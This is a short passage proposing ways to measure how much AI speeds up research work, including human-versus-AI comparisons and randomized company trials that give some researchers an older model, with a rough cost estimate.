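Assessors still have to infer AI's effect from records unless a company runs an experiment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams, people would no longer be adding much to that kind of work. The comparison is expensive because it needs skilled researchers and matched tasks, and its results may depend on who takes part. Where a test already has scores for human experts, adding an AI-only group costs little.

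A company could also run a trial on its real projects. METR's recent trial was weakened because developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, but a company can decide who works on what. It could randomly assign some projects to researchers who use last year's model instead of the latest one. That would measure the effect of a year's improvement in AI, and researchers would accept it more easily than a ban on using AI.

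A company can run this test without losing much research. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, and its latest model makes them three times as productive as last year's model did. If 20 of them used the older model for three months, they would lose two-thirds of their output, which is about 1.3% of the company's research for that period. Twenty people might be too few for a precise estimate, especially if their projects varied greatly, but a threefold effect should be easier to detect than the effects in METR's trials, which were all under 20% in either direction.

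The trial would measure labour uplift, not the company's pace of progress. To estimate that pace, the company would have to give some teams the newer model and a fixed compute budget, then follow their improvements into the next training run. This could take most of a year, which is a good reason to start before the 2027 forecasts can be checked.
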